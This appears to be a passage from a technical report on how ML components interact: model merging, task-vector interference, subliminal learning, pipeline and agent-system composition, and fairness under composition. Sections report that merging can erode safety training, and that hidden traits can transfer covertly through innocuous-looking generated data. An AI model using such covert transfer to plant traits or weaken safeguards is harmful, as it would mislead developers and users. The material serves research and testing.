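Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, worked out what a model must satisfy for task vectors to act independently. Let *f*(*x*; θ) be the output of a model with weights θ on input *x*, and let each task have its own set of inputs, with no overlap between the sets. A model is *weight disentangled* if

*f*(*x*; θ<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>τ<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>*T*</sub>τ<sub>*T*</sub>) equals

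- *f*(*x*; θ<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>*t*</sub>τ<sub>*t*</sub>) if *x* is an input for task *t*
- *f*(*x*; θ<sub>0</sub>) if *x* belongs to none of the tasks.

On a photo of a traffic sign, the satellite vector must therefore have no effect, so the merged model must give the same output as a model with only the traffic-sign vector. Then *Y*(A and B) equals *Y*(A) and *Y*(B) equals *Y*(neither), so the four terms cancel and the interaction is zero.

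The condition requires the tasks to have separate inputs, which is hard to arrange in a language model. For example, a request to summarise a doctor's visit in French is an input for both a model specialised in medicine and one specialised in French, and the condition doesn't specify what a merged model should do with it. The condition also doesn't require accuracy, since a merged model could meet it while reproducing a specialised model's mistakes.

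Real models meet the condition only approximately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the *disentanglement error* for pairs of tasks. This is the rate at which the merged model's answer on each task differs from the answer of a model with only that task's vector added, summed over the two tasks. In CLIP, the error was small near the base model and grew when the coefficients α exceeded 1. Randomly initialised networks showed no disentanglement, so it must develop during pretraining.

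Because stacked layers multiply one another's effects, larger changes interact more. If vector A raises one layer's scaling factor from 1 to 1.2 and vector B does the same in the next layer, together they multiply the input by 1.44. Adding their separate effects would give 1.40, so the interaction is 0.04. Doubling both vectors gives 1.96 instead of 1.80, which quadruples the interaction to 0.16.

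An earlier theory held that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network's output is effectively a linear function of them. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying the same task vectors to a linear approximation of the smallest CLIP model. Average accuracy on the eight tasks was 57.1%, against 71.4% for the original network, so linearity cannot be the whole explanation. When they fine-tuned the linear approximation itself and added the new vectors, accuracy reached 76.5%. Developers can therefore make components easier to combine by changing how they train them.

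### Why merging usually needs a shared base model

A network with two hidden units shows how averaging can fail completely. The function relu(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. One unit computes relu(*x*), the other computes relu(−*x*), and the output is

relu(*x*) − relu(−*x*) = *x*.

For example, an input of 2 gives 2 − 0 = 2, and an input of −2 gives 0 − 2 = −2. Swapping the two units leaves the function unchanged but puts different numbers in each position:

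| Network | Unit 1, input weight | Unit 1, output weight | Unit 2, input weight | Unit 2, output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swapped | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, but averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs zero. The units in a ten-unit hidden layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways that all compute the same function, and two models trained from different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same order.

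Models fine-tuned from the same base usually avoid this problem because each unit starts in the same position with the same role, and fine-tuning is normally too slight to change it. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that combining the weights of such models combines their internal features in roughly the same way. For models from different bases, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) note in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that the developer must first align the units, which in the example above means undoing the swap before averaging.

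### Interference between task vectors

Task vectors from the same base model can still interfere. Suppose two specialists change the same weight by +0.003 and −0.003. The average change is 0, so the merged model keeps neither change. If the changes are +0.006 and 0, the average is +0.003, so the merged model keeps half of the first specialist's change.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure interference as the variance of the changes:

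*I* = (average of the squared changes) − (average change)².

Both examples have an interference of 9 (9 − 0 and 18 − 9), so Lee and colleagues also calculate how much of the interference comes from opposite signs. To predict whether a merge will fail, they use the score *c*√(*I*/*K*), where *K* is the number of specialists and *c* is a multiplier applied to the average change.

Several correction methods discard part of each task vector before combining the vectors. TIES keeps only the largest changes, chooses one sign for each weight, and discards any change with the other sign. If three specialist models change a weight by +5, +3 and −6, plain averaging gives only +0.67. TIES would choose the positive sign and discard the −6, which protects the first two models' changes but loses the third's. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

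#### Results in large language models

Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges of language models and found that seven performed well below the base model. One merge combined two Qwen models with 7 billion weights, a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist. The table gives their percentage scores on two mathematics tests and one programming test (HumanEval).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
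|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 84.4 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Programming specialist | 81.8 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Plain average | 22.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| TIES | 67.2 | 24.6 | 17.7 |
| PRISM | 81.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

Both specialists solved more than 80% of the GSM8K problems, but their plain average solved only 22%. PRISM, the researchers' own method, averages the vectors and then shrinks or removes changes that are small relative to the interference. It restored the GSM8K score almost completely, but the MATH-500 score stayed 23 points below that of the mathematics specialist, so PRISM did not fully combine the two specialisms.

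The interference score identified five of the seven failures, with no false positives. Lee and colleagues then used it to predict the outcomes of 14 further merges and were right about 12. In one case, they continued pretraining a Japanese specialist model and a biomedical one at a higher learning rate. Each improved in its own field, but averaging them became destructive. Improving two components separately can therefore make them harder to combine.

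Hitit and colleagues found milder effects with public fine-tuned versions of four Llama and Qwen models. Adding the task vectors of all 12 versions of a model raised its average score on 16 general tests by about 1 point. TIES raised it by 0.13 points, though they applied only a tenth of its merged change, which keeps a model close to its base. Iso-C, a method that evens out the strength of different directions in the merged change, lowered the score by 5.4 points. Like MMLU in the editing experiments, these general tests don't measure whether the merged model keeps each specialist's skill.

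In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged eight specialists at a time and found that the choice of tasks mattered more than the merging method. When they averaged eight Qwen specialists with 7 billion weights each, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.5% on a sentiment test, but from 78.9% to 19.7% on WNLI, a test of understanding pronouns. WNLI is very small, so the exact figure is unreliable, but four other merging methods also did badly on it.

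Cao and colleagues found that conflicts between weights barely correlated with failure, while differences between the specialists' internal representations correlated strongly. This seems to contradict the success of Lee and colleagues' interference score, which uses only weights. The results may differ because Cao and colleagues' four weight measures are all ratios or angles, which ignore the overall size of the changes, while the interference score grows with it. Both studies found that counting opposite signs predicts failure poorly, and in Lee and colleagues' study, more opposite signs even went with less failure.

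Researchers also disagree about whether being easy to merge is a property of a single model. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, conclude that it depends on the merging method and the partner tasks. *Will it Merge?* (2026) reports that the most mergeable updates stay stable whatever they are merged with, and that merging does less damage on tasks the base model already did well. The two findings are compatible if only some updates depend heavily on their partners. A small improvement to an existing skill may be close to modular, unlike a new skill that requires large changes.

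### Merging in sequence

A single equal-weight average has no order effect, because (A + B + C)/3 is the same however the developer lists the models. But a developer who receives models one at a time may merge each new arrival with the result so far. If each merge gives both sides half the weight, the first produces (A + B)/2 and the second produces

A/4 + B/4 + C/2.

If a developer averages models A and B, then averages the result equally with C, C gets half the weight and A and B get a quarter each. Putting C first and A last gives half the weight to A. With ten models merged this way, the first two would each have a weight of only 1/512. The developer can keep all the weights equal by giving the third model a weight of 1/3 when it is added, the fourth 1/4, and so on.

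More elaborate methods can favour earlier models instead. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) compares two ways of removing the overlap between eight image-classification task vectors. Filtering every vector against all the others gave an average accuracy of 88.0%. Filtering each new vector only against the earlier ones gave 69.6%, with most of the loss on later tasks. Accuracy was 99.6% on handwritten digits, an early task, but 36.1% on scene recognition, a late one. The sequential version kept slightly more of the vectors' total size, so the amount removed does not explain the difference.

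Other tests found much smaller order effects. *Benchmarking Data-Free Continual Model Merging for Whole-Slide Image Survival Analysis* (2026) merged models that predict patients' survival from tissue images, and the main accuracy measures differed by less than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, across three task orders. *BACAM* (2026) merged agents for tasks such as online shopping and web search, and the standard deviation across orders was at most about 2 percentage points on any task. These results show that a good method can limit order effects, but they cover only a few orders.

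Sequential merging can work better than parallel merging when training continues between merges. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) found it about 5% better after 20 tasks. In that setting, each new round of training starts from the latest merged model, so later components can adapt to earlier ones. The benefit therefore may not apply to a developer who downloads finished models and merges them.

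### The effect on safety training

Merging can weaken a model's safety training without noticeably changing what it knows. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports the results of averaging instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their own base models in different proportions. As the base model's share rose, scores on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model avoids toxic text, fell to around the base models' level of 43–60%. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen.

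The paper argues that any such merge must be at least as safe as the base model. That does not follow from the averages, because a merged network can behave unlike either parent, as the two-unit example shows. The base model is also the wrong comparison for a company replacing an instruction-tuned model, since its users would lose protections they already had.

Merging a model with one specialised for safety does not guarantee a good result. In *AlignMerge* (2025), some plain merges leaked technical hints in response to harmful requests and also became worse at ordinary tasks. More selective merging can help. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), merging only 29 adapter layers of a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on mathematics made it less harmful than the original instruction-tuned model. Its accuracy on GSM8K also rose to 78.5%, slightly above that of the fine-tuned model. Adapters that are acceptable on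 their own can still produce an unacceptable model when combined, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that testing each capability in isolation can miss such interference.

### Subliminal learning

The importance of a shared base model extends to training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though that output has no apparent connection to the trait. A replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, used the following design:

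1. The researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love a particular animal, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. They filter out badly formatted answers and anything other than numbers, and keep 10,000 continuations.
3. They fine-tune a *student*, a fresh copy of the same base model, on these numbers without the original instruction.
4. They fine-tune a control student on numbers from a model that received no such instruction.
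5. They ask both students to name their favourite animal.

The student often acquired the teacher's trait. In an extension of the experiment to politicians, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which starts at 0. Its answer to a number prompt is 2*w*, and its liking for owls is 3*w*. Making the teacher like owls raises *w* to 1, so its answer to the number prompt becomes 2. A student that learns to answer 2 also ends up with *w* = 1 and the same liking for owls. If another model uses separate weights for numbers and owls, training it on the same data doesn't change its liking for owls.

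Cloud and colleagues' theoretical argument generalises this. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change *d*, and the matrix *J* records how strongly each weight affects the outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One step of training on the squared error moves the student's weights by η*J*<sup>T</sup>*Jd*, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this movement with *d* is η‖*Jd*‖², which cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher. This doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different and the argument fails.

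#### Does the base model have to be the same?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a skill. A teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and students were trained on those answers. A student from the same base model gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting. A student from another base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

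*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer without them. They trained many students on numbers and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did. These are the results for small Pythia models:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
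|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last column leaves out students that did not beat every control, so the typical gain across all students was even smaller in the lower rows. A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference with number sequences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) may explain why. It found that the internal direction representing a trait in one model is less reliable for recognising text that another model produced under the influence of that trait.

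Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word or word fragment, instead of on finished text. The preference then transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs with a shared base no longer had a consistent advantage. Most of the detailed experiments used models with only 160 million weights, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger models.

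#### Other limits

Subliminal learning also varies between models and training methods. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. Some Qwen student models became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so adapters aren't always necessary. The effect also depends on the prompt. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. An evaluation that uses a different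 prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss most of the effect.

Inspecting the data may not reveal the problem either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. If the clinic's developer buys training examples generated by another model, it should ask which base model generated them, then test the fine-tuned app for unwanted changes with the prompts it will use in deployment.

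## Connecting models in pipelines and agent systems

Developers can also connect trained models without changing their weights, so that one model's output becomes another's input. In a *pipeline*, the components run in a fixed sequence. In an *agent system*, several models exchange messages or call tools, and often choose the next step themselves. Unlike training stages, these components can't overwrite one another's weights, but they still interact because each one changes what the next receives.

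If *f* is the first component and *g* the second, the system computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). Replacing *f* with *f′* does not change *g*, but *g* now receives *f′*(*x*), which may be unlike any input its developers used to train or test it.

### A blender on top of a cake

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photos. It has three components:

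1. A *detector* looks at the photo and lists the words it recognises, from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a score for each.
2. A *language model* turns these words into 500 likely sentences without seeing the photo.
3. A *ranker* compares the sentences with the photo and picks the best match.

For one photo, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photo contained no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model built an implausible sentence around the word and ranked it 108th out of 500. The ranker then chose that sentence despite the low score for "blender".

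Kästner and colleagues observe that no component worked perfectly and none compensated enough for the others. The detector made the first mistake, but its score indicated uncertainty. The language model received a wrong word, and the ranker had no particularly good sentences among its top candidates. Blaming any one component would require a rule, which nobody has written, for how much uncertainty a detector may pass on and how much a ranker must catch.

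Nushi and colleagues therefore asked instead how much the captions would improve if each component worked better. They paid online workers to correct a component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had workers judge the captions for 1,000 photos.

| Components corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
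| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain is 29.1, so the components were close to additive on average. The 1.6-point difference could well be chance.

Results for individual photos were less consistent. For a picture of a teddy bear on a keyboard, the detector wrongly listed "computer", and the caption put the bear on top of a computer. After workers corrected the list, the caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, apparently because the language model assigned a higher probability to a person in glasses than to a bear in glasses. Correcting only the words for activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%, partly because the language model turned correct words into sentences such as "A woman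 holding an office". Corrections that help some photos and harm others can cancel out, so a small average interaction doesn't show that components are modular on every input.

The ranker also depended on the components before it. For 19.2% of the photos, none of its ten best captions was satisfactory, so even a perfect choice among them could not have raised the system's score above 80.8%. Correcting all three components raised the score above that limit because the ranker received better words and sentences.

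### Why component scores do not fix the system's score

As in the earlier example of three components in sequence, a system's accuracy depends on how the components' errors overlap. Two components that are each right on 90% of inputs are both right on 80% to 90% of them. In general, if two components have accuracies *p* and *q*, the fraction of inputs on which both are right is at least *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*.

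Even this range assumes that each component's score stays the same inside the system. Suppose the first component is right on 90% of inputs, and the second is right on 90% of the inputs the first gets right and 30% of those the first gets wrong. The system is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time. Now suppose a developer replaces the first component with one that is right on 92% of inputs but words its answers in an unfamiliar way, and the second component's accuracy when the first is right drops to 85%. The system's accuracy falls to 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.3, or about 81%.

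### Improvements that make the system worse

Retraining the second component on the new wording might repair that example, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining is not always enough. They define a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that improves one component but makes a later one worse, even after engineers retrain the later one on the new outputs.

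Their main example is a system that finds cars and pedestrians with two side-by-side cameras. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one does, a shift called *disparity*. One model estimates the disparity at every pixel, a fixed program converts the estimates into points in three-dimensional space, and separate detectors search those points for cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues trained an old version of the disparity model to minimise depth errors and a new version to minimise disparity errors. The new version's average disparity error was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the old version. They then trained two detector designs on each version's outputs. The table gives average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better.

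| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, which explains the result for cars. If the depth in metres is 400 divided by the disparity, underestimating the disparity by 1 misplaces an object 10 metres away (disparity 40) by about 26 centimetres, but one 50 metres away (disparity 8) by about 7 metres. Training on disparity penalises both errors equally. The new model's disparity error was lower within 20 metres (1.21 instead of 1.32) but higher beyond that (1.20 instead of about 1.11), and most of the cars were relatively far away.

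The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate, so scores should have risen. But the detectors had also learned from distant pedestrians, whose points were probably noisier than before. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model scored higher than the old one, with 34.2 against 30.5 for Point-RCNN and 46.1 against 44.1 for Frustum PointNet. However, the 34.2 for Point-RCNN was still no improvement on the original system's 34.4.

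The 7-point drop for pedestrians with Point-RCNN is stronger evidence than the drops for cars, which are only about 1 point and have no error bars. Whether the new disparity model was an improvement also depends on the measure. A team that judged it by depth error, a measure closer to what the detectors need, might not have installed it.

An upgrade can also make a system worse by making two components more alike, as Wu and colleagues show with a constructed example. The same could happen in the clinic's app with two filters, either of which can block a summary. Suppose that out of 100 harmful summaries, filter A misses ten and filter B misses a different ten, so none gets through. A new version of A misses only eight, but B misses the same eight, so those eight now reach users.

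### When better components do help

Better components usually help. In the last column of the table, every detector scored at least 19 points higher with true disparities than with either model's estimates. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* that the performance of systems that call LLMs several times often rises with the performance of each component when the others stay fixed.

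One system finds an entry in a long table and then solves it. A typical entry is "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1, so the answer is 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but took 10.9 to be smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the numbers correctly but often picked the wrong entry. When one model did both jobs, Claude scored 0% and Gemini 30%. With Claude finding the entry and Gemini solving it, the system scored 100%.

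Chen and colleagues' method, LLMSelector, takes one component at a time, uses an LLM to judge how well each candidate model performs in that component, and assigns the best one to it. It beat the best single model by 70 and 56 points on two artificial table tasks, and by 5 to 9 points on four established benchmarks. The gains on the established benchmarks are a better guide to what a developer can expect. All the models are now old, so the particular pairings matter less than the method.

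The proof that LLMSelector finds the best combination assumes that the best model for one component stays the best regardless of which models fill the other components, and that improving one component never harms another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions can fail, and the second does fail in the captioning system.

Even when better components always help, their effects need not add up. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing each model by the score of the whole table system, but the search got stuck with GPT-4o mini in both roles. Replacing either copy alone didn't improve the score, although replacing both with the right models would have raised it to 100%. LLMSelector avoided this problem because it also evaluated each component's own output. Developers need both kinds of measurement, because a useful improvement to one component may not raise the system's score,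 and a change that raises a component's score can still harm the system.

### Filtering before or after summarising

The clinic's app has to summarise visits and remove home addresses, and its address filter can run on either the transcript or the summary. Suppose the filter deletes any sentence that contains both a house number and a street name. In this invented example, 40 of 1,000 transcripts contain such a sentence, and in another ten the house number and street name are in separate sentences, such as "Are you still on Mill Lane?" and "Yes, number 14."

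If the filter runs first, it deletes 40 sentences from the transcripts. If one of them is "I slipped on the steps at 14 Mill Lane", the summary omits the fall. The filter also misses the ten split addresses, which the summariser may rejoin, so up to ten full addresses could appear in the summary.

If the app summarises first, the summariser leaves out most of the addresses because they are medically irrelevant. Suppose 16 summaries still contain a full address and four mention only the street. The filter deletes the 16 sentences with full addresses but misses the four street names, any of which might identify a patient in a small village. It deletes fewer sentences than it would from the transcripts, but each one contains more information. The summariser also receives every address, which matters if another company runs it.

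Filtering at both points would catch the addresses that the summariser joins together but would still lose the 40 transcript sentences. The better order depends on how often patients split their addresses and how much the summariser leaves out, so the developer has to test both orders on real transcripts.

### The order of instructions, documents and turns

A prompt usually contains several instructions, and their order may affect how a model follows them. *Order Matters* (2025) describes a way to test this. The researchers give a model a task, such as writing a story, with several constraints, such as format and length. They then change the order of the constraints and score the response against each one. They do this both with all the constraints given in one round and with the constraints spread over several rounds. The clinic's developer could test the rules in the app's prompt the same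 way, starting with one order and its reverse.

Evidence seems to conflict on how much the order of retrieved documents matters. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested four models on questions about charts, placing the correct evidence at each position in a list of retrieved items. Accuracy was lowest when the evidence was in the middle. As the list grew from 5 items to 20, accuracy fell further in the middle but changed little at the two ends. But *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice et al., 2025) found that position had only a marginal effect in realistic retrieval systems. Rearranging passages to suit a model's preferred positions worked no better than shuffling them at random.

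Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to retrieval systems also finding misleading passages. For more than 60% of queries, the top ten results included at least one highly distracting passage. A favourable position increases the influence of distracting passages as well as relevant ones, so the benefits and harms tend to offset each other. The order effect therefore depends on the retriever, and order could matter again if the retriever found fewer distracting passages.

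A retriever can also pass on its own bias. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the retriever and kept the answering model, the prompt, the documents and their order fixed. The system's accuracy depended on where in a document the answer lay, and the pattern matched the retriever's training data. When the system passed on only the top result, an index of this dependence was 0.448 for the worst retriever and 0.104 for one trained on balanced data. With five results, the figures were 0.335 and 0.055. Someone who tested only the whole system might have blamed the answering model.

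#### Who speaks first

Agents that take turns can influence one another in the same way. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model debated with two weaker ones, and the group settled on the majority answer. The strong model's influence was 21 percentage points higher when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and the group was also more accurate. When the gap in ability was larger, speaking last reduced the strong model's influence less, but the loss of accuracy did not change significantly.

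Other experiments found that the effect of speaking first depends on what researchers measure and when. In *CalBench* (2026), agents negotiate meeting times while trying to keep their users' preferences private. Speaking first affected privacy but had almost no effect on the quality of the schedule, with an average excess cost of 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for the others. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent debated in all six possible orders. The order significantly affected the agents' attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All the agents leaned further right in the early rounds when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did, but these differences tended to disappear by the closing remarks. The neutral agent spoke first in the main experiments.

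### Independent and coordinated agents

Developers also choose how to connect agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with several arrangements, including independent agents whose outputs are joined at the end, agents that debate in rounds, and agents with both a coordinator and direct links to one another. Each arrangement failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Arrangements with some form of verification were better at containing errors than independent agents were.

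A simple model shows why checking helps. Suppose *n* agents each handle one subtask, each fails with probability *p*, their errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The group fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If five agents each do one subtask and independently fail 10% of the time, and any failure makes the group fail, the group fails 41% of the time. If a coordinator catches and corrects 80% of the errors, each subtask fails only 2% of the time and the group fails 9.6% of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves, under similar assumptions, that a group of *n* independent agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. This comparison is a little unfair to the group, because a single agent that did all five subtasks would also have five chances to fail.

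The same paper quotes much larger ratios from another study, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator, and warns that they are averages over very different tasks and systems. A ratio of failure rates can reach 17.2 only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time. The larger figures may instead reflect something like the second measure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, so reading them as the increase in failed tasks could be misleading.

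### Explanations and fairness along a supply chain

When different organisations supply the components, nobody may be able to test the whole system. Hopkins and colleagues used the graph of components introduced earlier to study two consequences of this.

The first concerns an employer who must explain why a hiring tool rejected an applicant but cannot inspect the suppliers' models. Each supplier provides a *local linear explanation*, which estimates how much its model's output changes when each input changes slightly. The employer combines these estimates with the chain rule from calculus. If three models in a row each double any small change, the true overall effect is a factor of 8. If each supplier reports 2.2 instead of 2, the employer calculates 10.6, which is a third too high. With five models, the result would be 61% too high.

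Hopkins and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected squared error of the combined explanation, assuming that the suppliers' errors are random and average zero. The bound contains a term *C*<sup>*d*−1</sup>, where *d* is the length of the chain and *C* depends on the models and the size of the errors. As the chain gets longer, the bound grows exponentially if *C* is greater than 1 and levels off if *C* is less than 1.

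They then simulated branching chains of small neural networks and compared each combined explanation with one calculated from the whole system. The two pointed in more different directions as the chains became longer and wider. Applicants who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. The data were artificial and the study covered only one family of explanations, so it is better evidence for the trend than for its size in real hiring tools. An employer could avoid the problem by querying the entire chain, but a single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and suppliers may charge for each one.

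In the second study, on fairness, Hopkins and colleagues trained models to tell land birds from water birds in photos, with the background (land or water) standing in for a sensitive attribute such as race. They varied how heavily they penalised the base models for unfairness, then fine-tuned only the final layer for a downstream developer with its own fairness goals. The rest of the base model therefore worked like a fixed first component that passed its features to a new second one.

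In an experiment by Hopkins and colleagues with more than 10,000 models, stronger fairness penalties on the base model led to a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness downstream. The base model's fairness criterion also mattered more than the downstream developer's. According to their theory, the downstream developer can undo the upstream constraint but must give up something else. A developer who could fine-tune every layer might have more freedom, but the experiment did not test this. Hopkins and colleagues do not conclude that base models should ignore fairness, since that choice would also have downstream effects.

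#### Fair components in an unfair system

Components can each be exactly fair and still form an unfair system. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for a given purpose have similar chances of each outcome. If *D*(*u*, *v*) measures how different two people *u* and *v* are for that purpose, and *p<sub>u</sub>* and *p<sub>v</sub>* are their chances of a positive outcome, then |*p<sub>u</sub>* − *p<sub>v</sub>*| must not exceed *D*(*u*, *v*).

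Suppose a website has room for one advert, and two advertisers compete to show it to Ann and Ben, who are equally qualified for a job. The employer bids for each of them with 50% probability, which is fair. A shop that sells household goods bids for Ann with 80% probability and for Ben with 20%, which is also fair for the shop's purpose, because Ann is much more interested in its products. If the bids are independent and the shop wins whenever both bid, Ann sees the job advert 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time and Ben sees it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

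Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the tie-breaking rule, for example by giving priority to the other advertiser, does not remove the problem in general. For any two tasks on which people can differ, and any tie-breaking rule, some pair of individually fair classifiers produces an unfair result, though not necessarily every pair. They also cite Lambrecht and Tucker's research on adverts that were meant to be gender-neutral but reached men and women unequally because other advertisers competed harder for certain groups.

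The result matters for the debate about specifications because each advertiser meets an exact specification, but no requirement covers the system as a whole. Dwork and Ilvento also show that unfair components can sometimes form a fair system, so testing components separately cannot establish whether the system is fair.

Their remedy is to choose an advertiser at random first and then run only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, Ann and Ben both see the job advert 25% of the time. However, the space stays empty more often. Ann's chance of seeing any advert falls from 90% to 65%, and Ben's falls from 60% to 35%.

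### Ways to limit interaction

One approach is to restrict what components pass to one another. Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating a model's scores, so that answers with a score of 0.57 are right 57% of the time, or standardising the features it passes on. A replacement model's outputs would then be more like the old model's. They did not test this, and it probably would not have helped the car detector, because the new disparity model made fewer errors on near objects but more on far ones.

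A narrow interface also discards information. The captioning system's language model received only words and scores, which made it easy to replace, but without the photo it could not determine who was wearing the glasses. Nushi and colleagues mention giving it the photo as a possible design change. That could improve the captions, but the model might then depend on the photo in ways that nobody can see from the list of words.

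Another approach is to put checks between components. The results for agents suggest that this keeps errors from spreading, but each check adds cost and delay and can make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of those but rejects 5% of the good ones. It stops 80 bad summaries and 45 good ones, so someone has to review 125 summaries, and 20 bad ones still get through. The checker is also one more component that can interact with the others. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), which describes a self-improving system for detecting fake medical images, recommends that such checks be simple enough to audit and that something outside the system check them.

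The same system shows why a developer should retest the whole after a change. In one experiment it accepted seven changes at once, each of which had looked safe individually. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, reversing the earlier balance between its two kinds of error. Ten more rounds of self-improvement did not fix this. Installing such changes one at a time and retesting after each makes it easier to see which one caused a problem, but seven changes then require seven tests.

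Retesting can be fairly cheap if the developer judges only the final output. Nushi and colleagues paid workers $250 to evaluate the captions for 1,000 photos, while the full procedure, with corrections to every component, cost $1,850. After swapping a component, a developer could run the cheaper test first and pay for the corrections only if the results get worse. The test should score important groups of inputs separately, such as near and far objects, because the average can improve while results for the most important group get worse. The developer should also keep the old component until testing is finished, since further changes may not restore the earlier performance.

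## Attributing an output to its components

If the clinic's app leaves a drug out of a summary, the developer may ask which components were in the app that day, which of them would have to be removed for the drug to reappear, or how to divide the compensation among the suppliers. The developer can establish what was present from a log of versions. To find out which components made a difference, the developer has to remove or replace something and run the app again. Dividing the compensation also requires a rule, because no measurement can determine who should pay for an effect that two components produced together.

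### Removing one component at a time

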